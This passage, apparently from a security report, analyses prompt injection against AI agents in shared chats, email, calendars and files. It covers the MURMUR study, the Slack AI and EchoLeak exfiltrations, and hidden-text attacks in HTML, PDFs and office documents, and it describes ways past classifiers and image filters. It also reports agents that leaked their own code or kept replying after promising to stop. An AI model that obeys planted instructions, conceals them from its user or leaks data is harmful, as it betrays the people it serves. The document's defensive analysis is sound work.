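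The agent's access depends on the room, not on the person asking. An administrator attaches credentials to a room or workspace, and every member who can use the agent there shares them. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) contrasts this with Slack's own GitHub integration, which uses each user's credentials and can access only what that user can. Pluto Security, another security company, describes the requester and the acting identity as "decoupled". This arrangement can be safer than giving the agent access to one person's whole mailbox, because the administrator can limit what the credentials cover. But a member with no access to a code repository can have the agent read it for them. Tenable reports that Anthropic plans to offer additional checks on each user and one-time approvals for sensitive actions.

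Members can now also let the agent use their own accounts in a shared room. According to dsebastien in *Claude Tag*, the agent asks the account's owner for permission in a prompt that only they can see, and the owner can review each result before the agent posts it. This review matters because the agent may be combining private documents with text from the rest of the room.

### Every member is a possible author

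Anyone who can post in a room can put text into the agent's context, so each new member adds to the risk. Suppose each member independently has a 0.5% chance of posting hostile text within a year, deliberately or because someone has stolen their account. By the formula for repeated attacks, the chance that at least one member does so is about 10% in a room of 20 and 63% in a room of 200. The 0.5% is invented, and accounts in one company are not really independent, but a room can become risky even if no single member is very suspicious.

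In a public room, exposure effectively depends on how many people could join. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that where anyone can join, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control" for whatever the bundle grants. An open invitation once exposed only a conversation, but it can now also let a stranger use a database.

Group chats can include people from outside the company, either as guests or in rooms shared with another company. By default, Claude Tag does not answer in either kind of room. An administrator can turn it on with access limited to the room. The room then inherits no credentials, instructions or memory from the workspace, and the agent cannot search other rooms. Anything the administrator attached directly to the room can remain available, including to the other company's staff. Guests cannot approve the agent's requests for permission, but they can have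 it change the room's saved notes, so their influence can outlast the conversation.

Restricting who can give a model instructions does not stop other people's messages from reaching it. If an organisation limits Claude Tag to certain roles, an excluded member's replies still reach the model, marked as coming from someone who cannot use Claude Tag. The model is supposed to treat them as background and not act on them, so this protection again relies on a label. OpenClaw lets its users go further and drop history, quotes and forwarded text from anyone not on the allowlist. A middle setting does the same but keeps a message that an approved member has explicitly quoted.

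Such filters work only if every route into the context passes through them. *Duplicate Advisory*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, reports that thread history from Microsoft Teams bypassed the sender allowlist in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31. (OSV withdrew the entry because another one covered the same flaw.) A separate flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.3, could give someone on Slack the agent access intended for another Slack identity. OSV advised users who had not yet updated to identify people by their permanent Slack IDs.

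Group chats can include other agents as well as people. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who owned neither of two agents told each to reply to the other's posts. The agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In another test, one of the two mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare itself with the copy. It recovered after about six minutes. In a separate case, the other agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute the conversation. A model's promise to stay silent is unreliable if the software keeps triggering it.

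### How one user's message alters another's task

The most direct test of contamination comes from Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, who call it cross-user poisoning. In their set-up, several groups of users share one agent. The software keeps a single transcript

H_t = (m₁, …, m_t),

where each entry records a role, a speaker, the text and any tools the agent used. Users see only the messages about their own task, but the agent reads the whole transcript every time it answers. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the transcript. An attack succeeds if the agent later carries out the attacker's chosen actions while serving someone else.

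The researchers adapted 111 tasks from existing benchmarks for airline bookings, office work and Slack, and paired them with 14 attacks to make 495 combinations. A language model played the users. The table gives success rates per scenario, with one attack and one innocent user's task in each session. For the simulated Slack workspace, the last two columns compare cross-user attacks with ordinary indirect injections, which were placed in content that the agent retrieved through tools.

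| Model | Cross-user, all settings | Cross-user, with input filter | Cross-user, Slack only | Indirect injection, Slack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 82% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 46% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 98% | 1.0% |

These models are now old, so the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the rates themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted nearly all the injections in tool output but almost none of those from another user. Patlan and colleagues explain that models distinguish between system, user and assistant text but not between one user and another. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a retrieved document, but an agent that ignored instructions from users would be useless to a team. A filter that flags every instruction would also flag much of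 the normal conversation.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the user role. Patlan and colleagues describe the attacks as ordinary-looking messages, but the wrapper they used in the simulations imitated administrator notices, assistant replies and entries in the assistant's memory. The indirect injections used a different, standard wrapper. The gap therefore also reflects the effect of the forged entries, and the experiment does not show how well a plainly worded request would have worked.

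Successful attacks also spread between tasks. With five tasks running at once, at least one was compromised in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. Most successful attacks affected four or five of the tasks, even though the attacker had stopped posting. Patlan and colleagues also found that the average number of compromised tasks rose as they added more, though part of that rise is automatic, since a session with one task cannot have two compromised. Their sessions without an attacker give more convincing evidence about the effect of adding tasks. GPT-4.1 handled three or four simultaneous tasks about as well as one, but at five it completed fewer of them and made more tool calls, apparently because it confused them.

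Two live products had the same weakness. On their own Discord server, the researchers got around the assistant Continua's safeguards and made it put one user's link into another user's reminder. With ElizaOS, an agent framework that can make cryptocurrency payments, text planted on Discord redirected a payment that a user later requested on the social network X. The two platforms shared one memory, and the software made the payment based on how the model read that memory. The confirmed transfers were for tiny amounts on a test network. ElizaOS blocked many simpler attempts, and the refusals recorded in its history made it harder to fool afterwards.

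*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studied models serving several users but did not focus on planted instructions. Leading models did not keep stable priorities when users' aims conflicted, and their privacy violations increased as interactions went on. Because written policies and request filters had very uneven effects, the paper warns against assuming either is enough. The scenarios were synthetic, and the results may not carry over to real organisations.

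### Separating the conversations

Patlan and colleagues defend the agent by showing it less of the transcript. When a user first writes, a small model decides whether the message belongs to an existing task or a new one. From then on, the agent sees only the history and tool results from that user's task group. With this defence, no attack succeeded in any of the three settings.

The zero is limited evidence for the defence because the attackers in this test were not working on their victims' tasks, so separating the groups removed the hostile text from the victims' context. The defence does nothing against a member of the same group, and Patlan and colleagues note that an attacker might create several accounts to get into different groups. The defence also depends on the small model sorting messages correctly, and users lose context they need when it makes mistakes. GPT-4.1's task success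 fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in the Slack setting and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting, but rose from 72.0% to 75.1% in the office setting.

Stored memory needs the same separation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the MemLeak experiment, in which an agent that searched a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Three measures could each block this: dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner before the model receives it. All three require the software to record who owns each entry, and none suits a memory that a team deliberately shares.

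### The Slack AI case of August 2024

Restricting what each user can read does not always protect them from injected instructions. Slack AI answered questions about a workspace using any message the asker was allowed to see. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how an attacker could exploit this to steal the asker's data by posting a message in a public channel.

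In the security company's demonstration, a developer had saved an API key (a password for software) in a private room that only she could read. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public room with no other members and posted an instruction there about how to answer questions on that key. When the developer asked Slack AI for her key, the search retrieved both messages, because she could read both, and put them into one context. The model followed the attacker's instruction and replied with a misleading link that would send the key to the attacker if the developer clicked it.

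The attacker never gained access to the private room and did not need to know the key. The developer would also have had trouble tracing the attack, because the answer cited only her own private room and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, where the planted text added a phishing link to a summary of a colleague's messages, Slack AI did cite the attacker's room, so citations were not a dependable way to trace an attack.

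PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video had been posted in a public room, where any workspace member could search for it, and called this "intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read the message, but PromptArmor's complaint was that the message could influence an answer containing private data. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, concluded that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. A more charitable reading is that Slack's reviewers were judging what that one video had exposed.

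PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack then deployed a patch. Slack said in a statement to ITPro (*Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*) that the attack had been possible only "under very limited circumstances" and that it had no indication of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain in the statement how the patch worked.

Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and Google Drive documents on the day of PromptArmor's report. PromptArmor argued that an attacker might no longer need an account, since an employee could download a file containing hidden instructions and upload it in good faith. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so this was an untested prediction. Slack let administrators turn the feature off.

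Limiting where an agent can post may not prevent data leaks either. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* later found that a Slack connector from Anthropic could leak data to an outside server even when it could post only to one private room, because Slack automatically fetched the links in the connector's messages.

### Does it help that colleagues are known?

In a small workplace chat, accountability can deter employees from giving an agent unauthorised orders. Unlike users of an anonymous forum, they have names, contracts and managers, and someone who tells an agent to leak a customer list in front of their colleagues is likely to lose their job. Claude Tag strengthens this deterrent by linking each result to a record of the session, including every tool call, which anyone in the chat can open.

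It is weaker for contamination, because colleagues first have to notice the problem and then trace it. In the Slack AI demonstration, the developer saw what looked like an error message, with a citation to her own notes. Tracing can also be harder if a member edits or deletes a post in a Claude Tag thread. The agent keeps what it has already received, so the thread that colleagues read later may not match what the model was given.

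Someone other than the owner may also control the account that posts a message. Mitiga's *007*, a security company's demonstration from November 2026, describes how a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code could send phishing messages to an entire organisation from an employee's trusted Slack account. PromptArmor cites past leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter as evidence that workspace accounts were already a risk. These examples show that a message from a familiar name may not be trustworthy, but not how often attackers use such accounts to manipulate an agent. Guests and other companies' staff are even less accountable, since the organisation that owns the agent does not employ them.

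Forwarded text is harder to deal with, because the person who posts it may have done nothing wrong. Suppose an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a thread and asks the agent to handle it. The employee is identifiable and honest, but the customer wrote the words. Patlan and colleagues add that even among friends or coworkers, one person's request can persist in the shared history and accidentally affect someone else's task. Disciplining the sender would not prevent either problem.

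## Email and calendars

An outsider can put text in front of an agent that reads email with only the owner's address, which may be printed on a business card. In a company's chat, the outsider would need an account or a member willing to paste the text in. An emailed message can also stay in the mailbox for weeks until the agent reads it, and the mailbox both holds information worth stealing and provides a way to send it out.

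MachineMail, a service that launched in early November 2026, gives agents their own email addresses, which they can use to sign up for services and reply to anyone. It scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, sees this as an admission of how exposed such an inbox is. A new inbox at least starts empty, whereas an agent connected to its owner's mailbox can search everything already there.

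### From delivery to the context

When an email arrives, the receiving server accepts or rejects it, and a spam filter sorts accepted mail. The mail program stores the message and usually indexes it for search. When the owner asks the assistant something or an automatic task runs, such as one that sorts new mail, the software fetches either the latest messages or those that best match the request and copies their text into the context. The model processes all of them, including any that the owner has never opened.

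Insinuator (2025), a security blog, describes prompt injection attacks on Shortwave, an email program with a built-in assistant. Each attack used a single email, and the most advanced ones worked without the owner interacting with that email. The email still had to get past Google's spam filter, because Shortwave follows Google's spam classifications.

Getting past the spam filter is only one of the conditions. The chance that an emailed injection works is roughly

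P(delivered) × P(fetched) × P(obeyed) × P(goal reached),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the owner asks for a summary of the latest mail, the software will fetch any message that has just arrived. If the owner asks about a particular project, it will fetch only messages that seem relevant, and McHugh points out that text the system never retrieves is useless to an attacker. The researchers who found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, dealt with this by writing one long email that covered many topics.

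The longer an attacker's message stays in the mailbox, the more chances it has to reach the model, even if it seems barely relevant. As an invented example, suppose each question has a 2% chance of fetching the message and the owner asks ten questions every working day. The chance that the software has fetched the message at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, after one week and about 98% after four weeks. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which real questions are not, because people keep returning to the same subjects.

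In their live test, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 2% to 20% for attacks by email. These rates cover only the steps after an email reaches the model, because the owner told the agent to check the five latest messages. In ordinary use, some hostile emails would never reach the model.

### Summarising, drafting and sending

What an injected instruction can achieve depends heavily on what the assistant can do with the mail. The table compares three common arrangements.

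| The assistant can | What an injected instruction can achieve | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | A false summary, an invented urgent task or a bad link; also a data leak if the app automatically loads images in the answer | The owner's doubts about the answer, but nothing the owner does can stop an automatic leak |
| Draft for approval | All of the above, and a reply with private data, false statements or the wrong recipient | The owner, who reads the draft before sending it |
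| Send by itself | All of the above, and messages that leave in the owner's name before anyone has read them | The model's refusal and any checks in the software |

An assistant that only summarises can still help a fraudster. Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, which would push the recipient towards a harmful attachment. According to Mascellino, Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. The employee would see that task in their own assistant's summary, where it might look more trustworthy than in a stranger's email. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test in which Forcepoint researchers altered a summariser's output without any sign of tampering visible to the reader.

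The description "summarise only" can also mislead. PromptArmor found that when a user asked Superhuman AI to summarise recent mail, one hostile email could make it submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* traces the leak to a rule that let the app load images from a Google web address that also hosts forms. The assistant did not need permission to send mail, because loading an image sent the data. Superhuman fixed the flaw promptly.

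When an agent can only draft emails, a person has to approve each message before it is sent. Nylas, which makes email tools for developers, points out that a person can delete an unwanted draft with one click but can't recall a sent message. It estimates that 80% of useful work by email agents is sorting, summarising and drafting, none of which requires permission to send. If that is roughly right, many owners could withhold this permission and still get most of the useful work.

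But this protection depends on how carefully the owner reads the draft. An owner is likely to notice a draft that forwards invoices to a stranger, but can much more easily miss one wrong figure in a reply to a real customer, especially in the thirtieth draft of the morning. Approval also applies only to sending, so a drafting assistant whose app loads images automatically can leak data the same way a summariser can.

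If an assistant can send email on its own, a single malicious email can be enough to make it leak data. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* reports a test in which the security company Varonis got an agent to forward fake customer data and mock passwords for a cloud service to an outside address.

Such an assistant can also do harm without revealing anything secret. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests an assistant that may send mail when this is clearly appropriate and should otherwise ask its user. A second model writes emails designed to make it reply without permission. A reply scores well only if it advances some business matter, such as by confirming a renewal or agreeing to terms, and a simple acknowledgement scores low. A high-scoring reply might commit the user to a contract, yet a filter that looks for confidential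 data would probably let it through.

The assistant has difficulty judging which requests to act on because replying to email is its job. When the owner asks it to deal with the morning's mail, an instruction to switch off a firewall has no obvious place in that task, but a request to confirm a renewal may well be part of it. The assistant then has to decide whether the owner would want to agree to the renewal, and the email cannot establish that.

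### EchoLeak

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in a case study, *EchoLeak*.

The sender needed only an employee's address and a message that ordinary email filters would accept, not an account at the company. The attack is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the message or click on anything, but it began only when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message.

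Copilot could not send email, so the attack used its answer to get data out. The hostile text was worded like a routine request to a human colleague, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. The model followed the instruction and put an image in its answer, with private data in the image's web address. The app automatically requested the image, sending the data out with the request. Microsoft's rules blocked images from unknown sites, but the researchers got around this by routing the request through a Microsoft service that the rules allowed. They also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

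According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, any documents or messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It did not give the attacker the whole mailbox at once, but Copilot could retrieve anything the employee could read. A question about a confidential project would therefore bring confidential material into the same context as the attacker's email.

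Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, which required no action from customers, and published an advisory in June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict its use of outside communications. Removing the links and images closes one way for data to leak out, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising instructions it should ignore. Excluding outside mail is more reliable, but an assistant that can't read customers' messages is of limited use to anyone who deals with customers.

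The flaw has no known victims. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Labs adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft for this, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That seems too strong, since PromptArmor had demonstrated a leak from Slack AI the previous August. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to require no specific user behaviour and place no limits on what data could leak. The Slack attack required a click, so it does not contradict this claim.

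### Calendar invitations to Gemini

Strangers can also put text in a calendar. They need only the owner's email address to send an invitation, as TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* explains, and they write its title and description. Google's Gemini assistant uses both to answer questions about the owner's schedule. An email search fetches only messages that seem relevant, but a question about today's meetings can make the assistant read every event on today's calendar. The owner may ask because they haven't looked at the events themselves.

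In 2025, researchers used this route to make Gemini act against its user. Dataconomy (2026) credits the security company SafeBreach with showing that attackers could use a malicious invitation to take control of Gemini's agents and leak data. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that attackers could also control internet-connected devices, and McHugh mentions smart-home control and surveillance through Zoom.

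The danger came from Gemini's connections to household devices and video calls, which a calendar cannot control by itself. Once Gemini accepted an instruction in an invitation, that instruction could use those connections.

A January 2026 finding suggests that Google had not completely closed the route. *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how the security company Miggo bypassed the calendar's privacy controls and reached information about private meetings by placing an instruction in an invitation's description. Miggo reported this to Google, which added new mitigations. According to Dataconomy, the researchers concluded that defences should consider context as well as suspicious wording. This makes sense, because an ordinary sentence about meetings can be harmless in one invitation and an attack in another.

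Both the 2025 research and Miggo's work were demonstrations, and no real victim is publicly known. They also show why letting an assistant create or edit events can be risky. Other people can often see an event's title and description, so an assistant that writes private information there may disclose it without sending an email.

### Manus and the single email

Manus is a general-purpose agent that carries out tasks on computers in the cloud. On 2 October 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* that security researchers at Salt Labs had found a way around its guardrails.

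Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* lists Gmail, Google Drive, the payment service Stripe and the code host GitHub among the services that an owner can connect to Manus. It also describes automations that an incoming email can start, so a stranger's message can trigger the agent without a request from the owner. Manus runs each task on a separate virtual machine, where the agent has full administrative rights and unrestricted network access. This separation helps protect the owner's computer, but it does little to protect a mailbox or payment account that the agent can use from inside the virtual machine.

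Adversa AI lists what an attacker might be able to reach through Manus, not what Salt Labs reached. Salt Labs' work was research, not an observed attack on customers, and neither a fix nor a real victim is confirmed. It is therefore much weaker evidence than EchoLeak of what a single email can cause, although Manus has far more ways to act than Copilot had.

### The invoice campaign of October 2026

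On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed criminals using text aimed at email agents in an invoice fraud. The company reported the campaign on 26 October, according to its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Trent (2026) describes the company's findings in detail in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

The visible part of the emails was ordinary fraud, aimed mainly at financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target company and included invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. A fake chain of earlier replies made the request look like part of an existing conversation, and a 10% discount that would soon expire added pressure.

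The emails also contained an instruction, hidden from human readers, for an agent to forward the message and its attached invoice to what looked like an accounts payable address at the target's own company. Trent suggests that this could get the invoice into a payment queue or in front of someone who expects to receive invoices. The attacker did not ask for any data, and a rule against agents sending mail outside the company would not have blocked the forwarded email.

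This is good evidence that criminals have tried the technique, but not that it worked. For the hidden part to succeed, the email had to arrive, an agent with permission to forward mail had to read it and obey, and someone had to pay. Sublime detected the emails and tested the hidden text on several models. Some models never mentioned the text, some included it in a summary, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not report that any agent forwarded the email or that any company lost money. It is also unclear whether the targets had agents that could have obeyed.

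Criminals could include such text even if it hardly ever worked, because it takes almost no effort to add. Microsoft (2026) describes a more conventional campaign of over a million emails, also with a faked thread and an invoice, that asked for payments of nearly $50,000. Suppose, using invented rates, that a campaign of that size carried a hidden instruction, that one recipient in 1,000 had an agent that could act on it, and that those agents obeyed 1% of the time. The expected number of successes would be 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.

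Other reports from the same period suggest that attacks on assistants were still uncommon. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing in the wild tried to make AI security tools classify a hostile email as safe. (Sublime calls these attacks "indirect" and attacks on assistants "direct", but both are indirect in the sense used here.) A month earlier, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to understate the problem. But victims may not notice an attack, and companies may not disclose one, so the true number could be higher.

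### What sender authentication establishes

Email was designed without a reliable way to check the sender's address, so a fraudster could put someone else's address in the "From" line. Three standards now help receiving servers detect this.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that can send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. It looks at the domain in the return address used for delivery, which may differ from the one in the "From" line.
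- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The receiving server checks it against a key that the signing domain has published. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

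A message passes DMARC if

(SPF passes and its domain matches "From") or (DKIM passes and its domain matches "From").

By default, two domains match if they belong to the same parent domain, so mail.example.com matches example.com.

A pass therefore shows that a system authorised to use the domain in the "From" line sent the message, but not who wrote it or whether the account's owner still controls the account. The checks do not cover the display name, so a stranger can put a chief executive's name next to their own address. A criminal can also register a new domain and set up all three standards correctly, or use a free account at a large provider whose mail already passes.

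The standards also don't check whether the text is true or safe to obey. A DKIM signature can cover the whole body of an email, including a fake exchange that the sender has typed below their own message. The signature confirms that this text arrived unchanged, but not that the earlier messages existed. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a faked thread alone misled a summariser. The emails in the October invoice campaign also contained faked threads.

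PowerDMARC, which sells DMARC services, argues that companies should enforce DMARC strictly to authenticate messages before an AI processes them. This is sensible for an agent that follows instructions from its owner's address, because an attacker might forge that address. But it would not have stopped EchoLeak, which did not depend on impersonation and could have been sent from a properly authenticated domain. Reputation checks have similar limits. The email in Barracuda's sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters based on the sender's reputation.

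Authentication is more useful as one condition in a rule about who can give the agent which instructions. The software could let the agent act only on messages that pass DMARC and come from an address on the owner's list, and treat all other mail as material to summarise. It should take the DMARC result from the receiving server's record, because a sender can write in the body of an email that the message is verified. Injected instructions could still arrive in text that a trusted sender forwards or from a stolen account, as they can in group chats.

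An agent that forwards mail can also undo some of this protection. If a controller's agent had obeyed the hidden instruction in the October campaign, accounts payable would have received the invoice from the controller's real account. The forwarded message would normally pass DMARC, even if the fraudster's original had failed.

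## Formatting, links and attachments

The October invoice emails could show one message to a financial controller and another to an email agent because an email exists in three versions. The sender writes the *source*, which for most mail is HTML, the code also used for web pages. The mail program turns the source into the *display*, which may omit parts of the source. Separate software copies text from the source into the model's context as the *extract*. Attached documents have the same three versions. The owner normally sees only the display and the model receives only the extract, so an attacker can include text that reaches the model but is hidden from the owner.

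Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, define a faithful extract by comparing its claims with those a person can see in the document. The extract is *sound* if it contains no material claim that the visible claims lack or contradict, so a hidden instruction makes it unsound. It is *complete* if it leaves out no visible claim that would change the result of the user's task, so a dropped footnote can make it incomplete.

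Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file, which has no formatting to hide text in, can carry an injection. Attackers therefore don't have to hide their instructions, and doing so mainly keeps the owner from noticing them.

### Forcepoint's test of an email summariser

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes an August 2026 test by X-Labs, the research group at the security company Forcepoint. He built a summariser in an isolated lab with invented data. An Outlook add-in sent each email's headers and body to a script, which joined them into one string and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5. The system prompt told the model only to summarise the email.

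Gibney then prepared two invoice emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained a hidden passage with a false amount and date, and instructions to use them without mentioning the passage. A reader of that email could see 537 of the 1,009 characters the model received. Before starting, Gibney chose four outcomes to check. He then ran each email through the summariser ten times.

| Outcome in the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
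|---|---|---|
| Gives the false amount | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gives the false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Names the person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gives the real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one, and no summary hinted that the email contained conflicting information.

Gibney fixed the outcomes in advance, so he couldn't pick a flattering measure afterwards. But the ten runs contain less information than they seem to. He set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero, so each run was close to a repeat of the one before. The result shows that one message worked on one system, but it is weak evidence of how often such messages work in general.

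Gibney also made the system as vulnerable as he could, with none of the usual protections. He states these limits in his own account but doesn't mention Forcepoint's commercial interest as a seller of email security. However, ReversingLabs reports him as saying that the attack "succeeds reliably in production conditions". The test can't show that, because it did not use a production system.

Gibney also notes that the injected email differed from the clean one in two ways: it contained hidden text, and that text gave instructions. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the software security organisation OWASP, thinks defenders should concentrate on the hiding. He told ReversingLabs that arbitrary injections are hard to detect, but that it is much easier to detect when someone has deliberately hidden text from the reader. He also said he had seen no evidence that the technique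 had become a routine, large-scale email attack.

### Office files and PDFs

Wilson's advice is harder to apply to office files, because many harmless ones contain text that the reader doesn't see. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined 2,229 files from public collections. Li found speaker notes, which a slide show does not display, in 71% of the presentations, and text formatted as hidden in 7% of the Word documents. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a displayed number differed materially from the stored one, usually because the sheet showed figures in thousands or another larger unit.

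Li tested whether such differences could mislead four chat assistants and four coding agents, using the versions their developers offered in October 2026. Li ran each of five attacks ten times on every system, for a total of 400 trials. An attack counted as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without noting any discrepancy.

| What the attack exploits | What a person sees | What the extract can contain | Success rate per attempt |
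|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden text | No mention of a security certificate | A claim that the company has one | 65% |
| A hidden part of a word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Text outside the main body | A footer with a pressure limit | No limit | 58% |
| The order of text boxes on a slide | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |

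The attacks succeeded in 64% of all trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. None of the files contained an instruction, so a detector looking for commands would have found nothing. The results also help answer the question that Gibney's test left open. Hidden text can corrupt an answer even if it contains no instructions, because the model treats it as part of the document.

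Products from the same company gave very different results. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. For Google, the figures were 100% for Gemini and 22% for the coding agent Antigravity. Li attributes the difference to how each product reads files, since the two more resistant agents unpacked the file and inspected its parts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the chat assistants received a general request for a summary while the agents received a task suited to each document.

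A second experiment provides better evidence that the extract caused the false answers. For four of the five attacks, Li gave three models the same questions with either a faulty extract or a correct one. All three models always gave the false answer with the faulty extract and the right answer with the correct one.

PDFs have similar problems for a different reason. A PDF can store the shapes that appear on the page separately from the information used to search, copy or read the text aloud, and the PDF standard does not require the two to agree. Liu and Ming found 25 ways they can differ, some of which involve no hidden text. They tested seven commercial AI services through their official APIs. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 differences led to a false answer in at least one of ten attempts, and nearly all of those did so in at least eight. When Liu and Ming removed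 the differences but kept the visible text and the question, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

A service can also change how it reads a PDF without telling the user. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 attacks in documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because it was reading images of the pages. In a 120-page document, 21 of the 25 succeeded, which suggests Gemini had switched to extracting text. Liu and Ming suspect the reason is cost, since processing page images gets more expensive as a document gets longer.

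Both studies planted false statements, so their figures are not injection success rates. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) did test injections, in documents for industrial tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%). Those that tried to falsify the result succeeded most often, at rates between 74% and 97% depending on the task.

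A detector is more likely to catch hidden instructions if it examines the file before other software extracts its text, because extraction can discard the positions and formatting that show a passage was hidden. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a detector that uses both the file's structure and its text. It correctly classified 95.9% of a test set of 973 injected PDFs and 973 harmless counterparts.

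The detector would still produce many false alarms in a normal office. If one in 10,000 incoming PDFs were hostile and the detector wrongly flagged 4.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 410 false alarms for each hostile file. The real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower, because all the test files were one-page, program-generated documents. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say their results do not show broad robustness in the real world.

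### Invisible characters and images

The Unicode text standard includes invisible characters. A sender can use them to write a message that the model receives but a person can't see. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) collected 8,308 responses from five models to trivia questions that had a different answer hidden in invisible characters.

Models with no hint about the hidden text and no tool for running code gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It came close to 100% for some models only when they had the tool and the system prompt told them about the hidden characters. A stranger who sends a document can't normally write to the system prompt, so the high rates reflect the models' ability to decode hidden text rather than an ordinary user's exposure.

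How the invisible characters are delivered may also matter. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested an agent with injections delivered as text or in files. By its rule-based measure, injections in invisible characters fully succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) when delivered in a file and in no runs when delivered as text. The agent may have processed the file with tools that made the characters readable, as in Graves's test, but the rates alone don't establish this.

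Images can carry instructions as ordinary lettering or in a form that people can't read. The Hacker News (2026) describes Cisco research in which a model could read instructions in an image that could look like noise to a text-searching filter. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested a subtly altered image on an OpenClaw agent on Discord with default settings. An untrusted user could post the image and get the agent to overwrite one of its own files, which could make it run harmful code or leak secrets later. They report that such images worked in cases where adaptive text injections had failed.

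### How links, images and previews let data out

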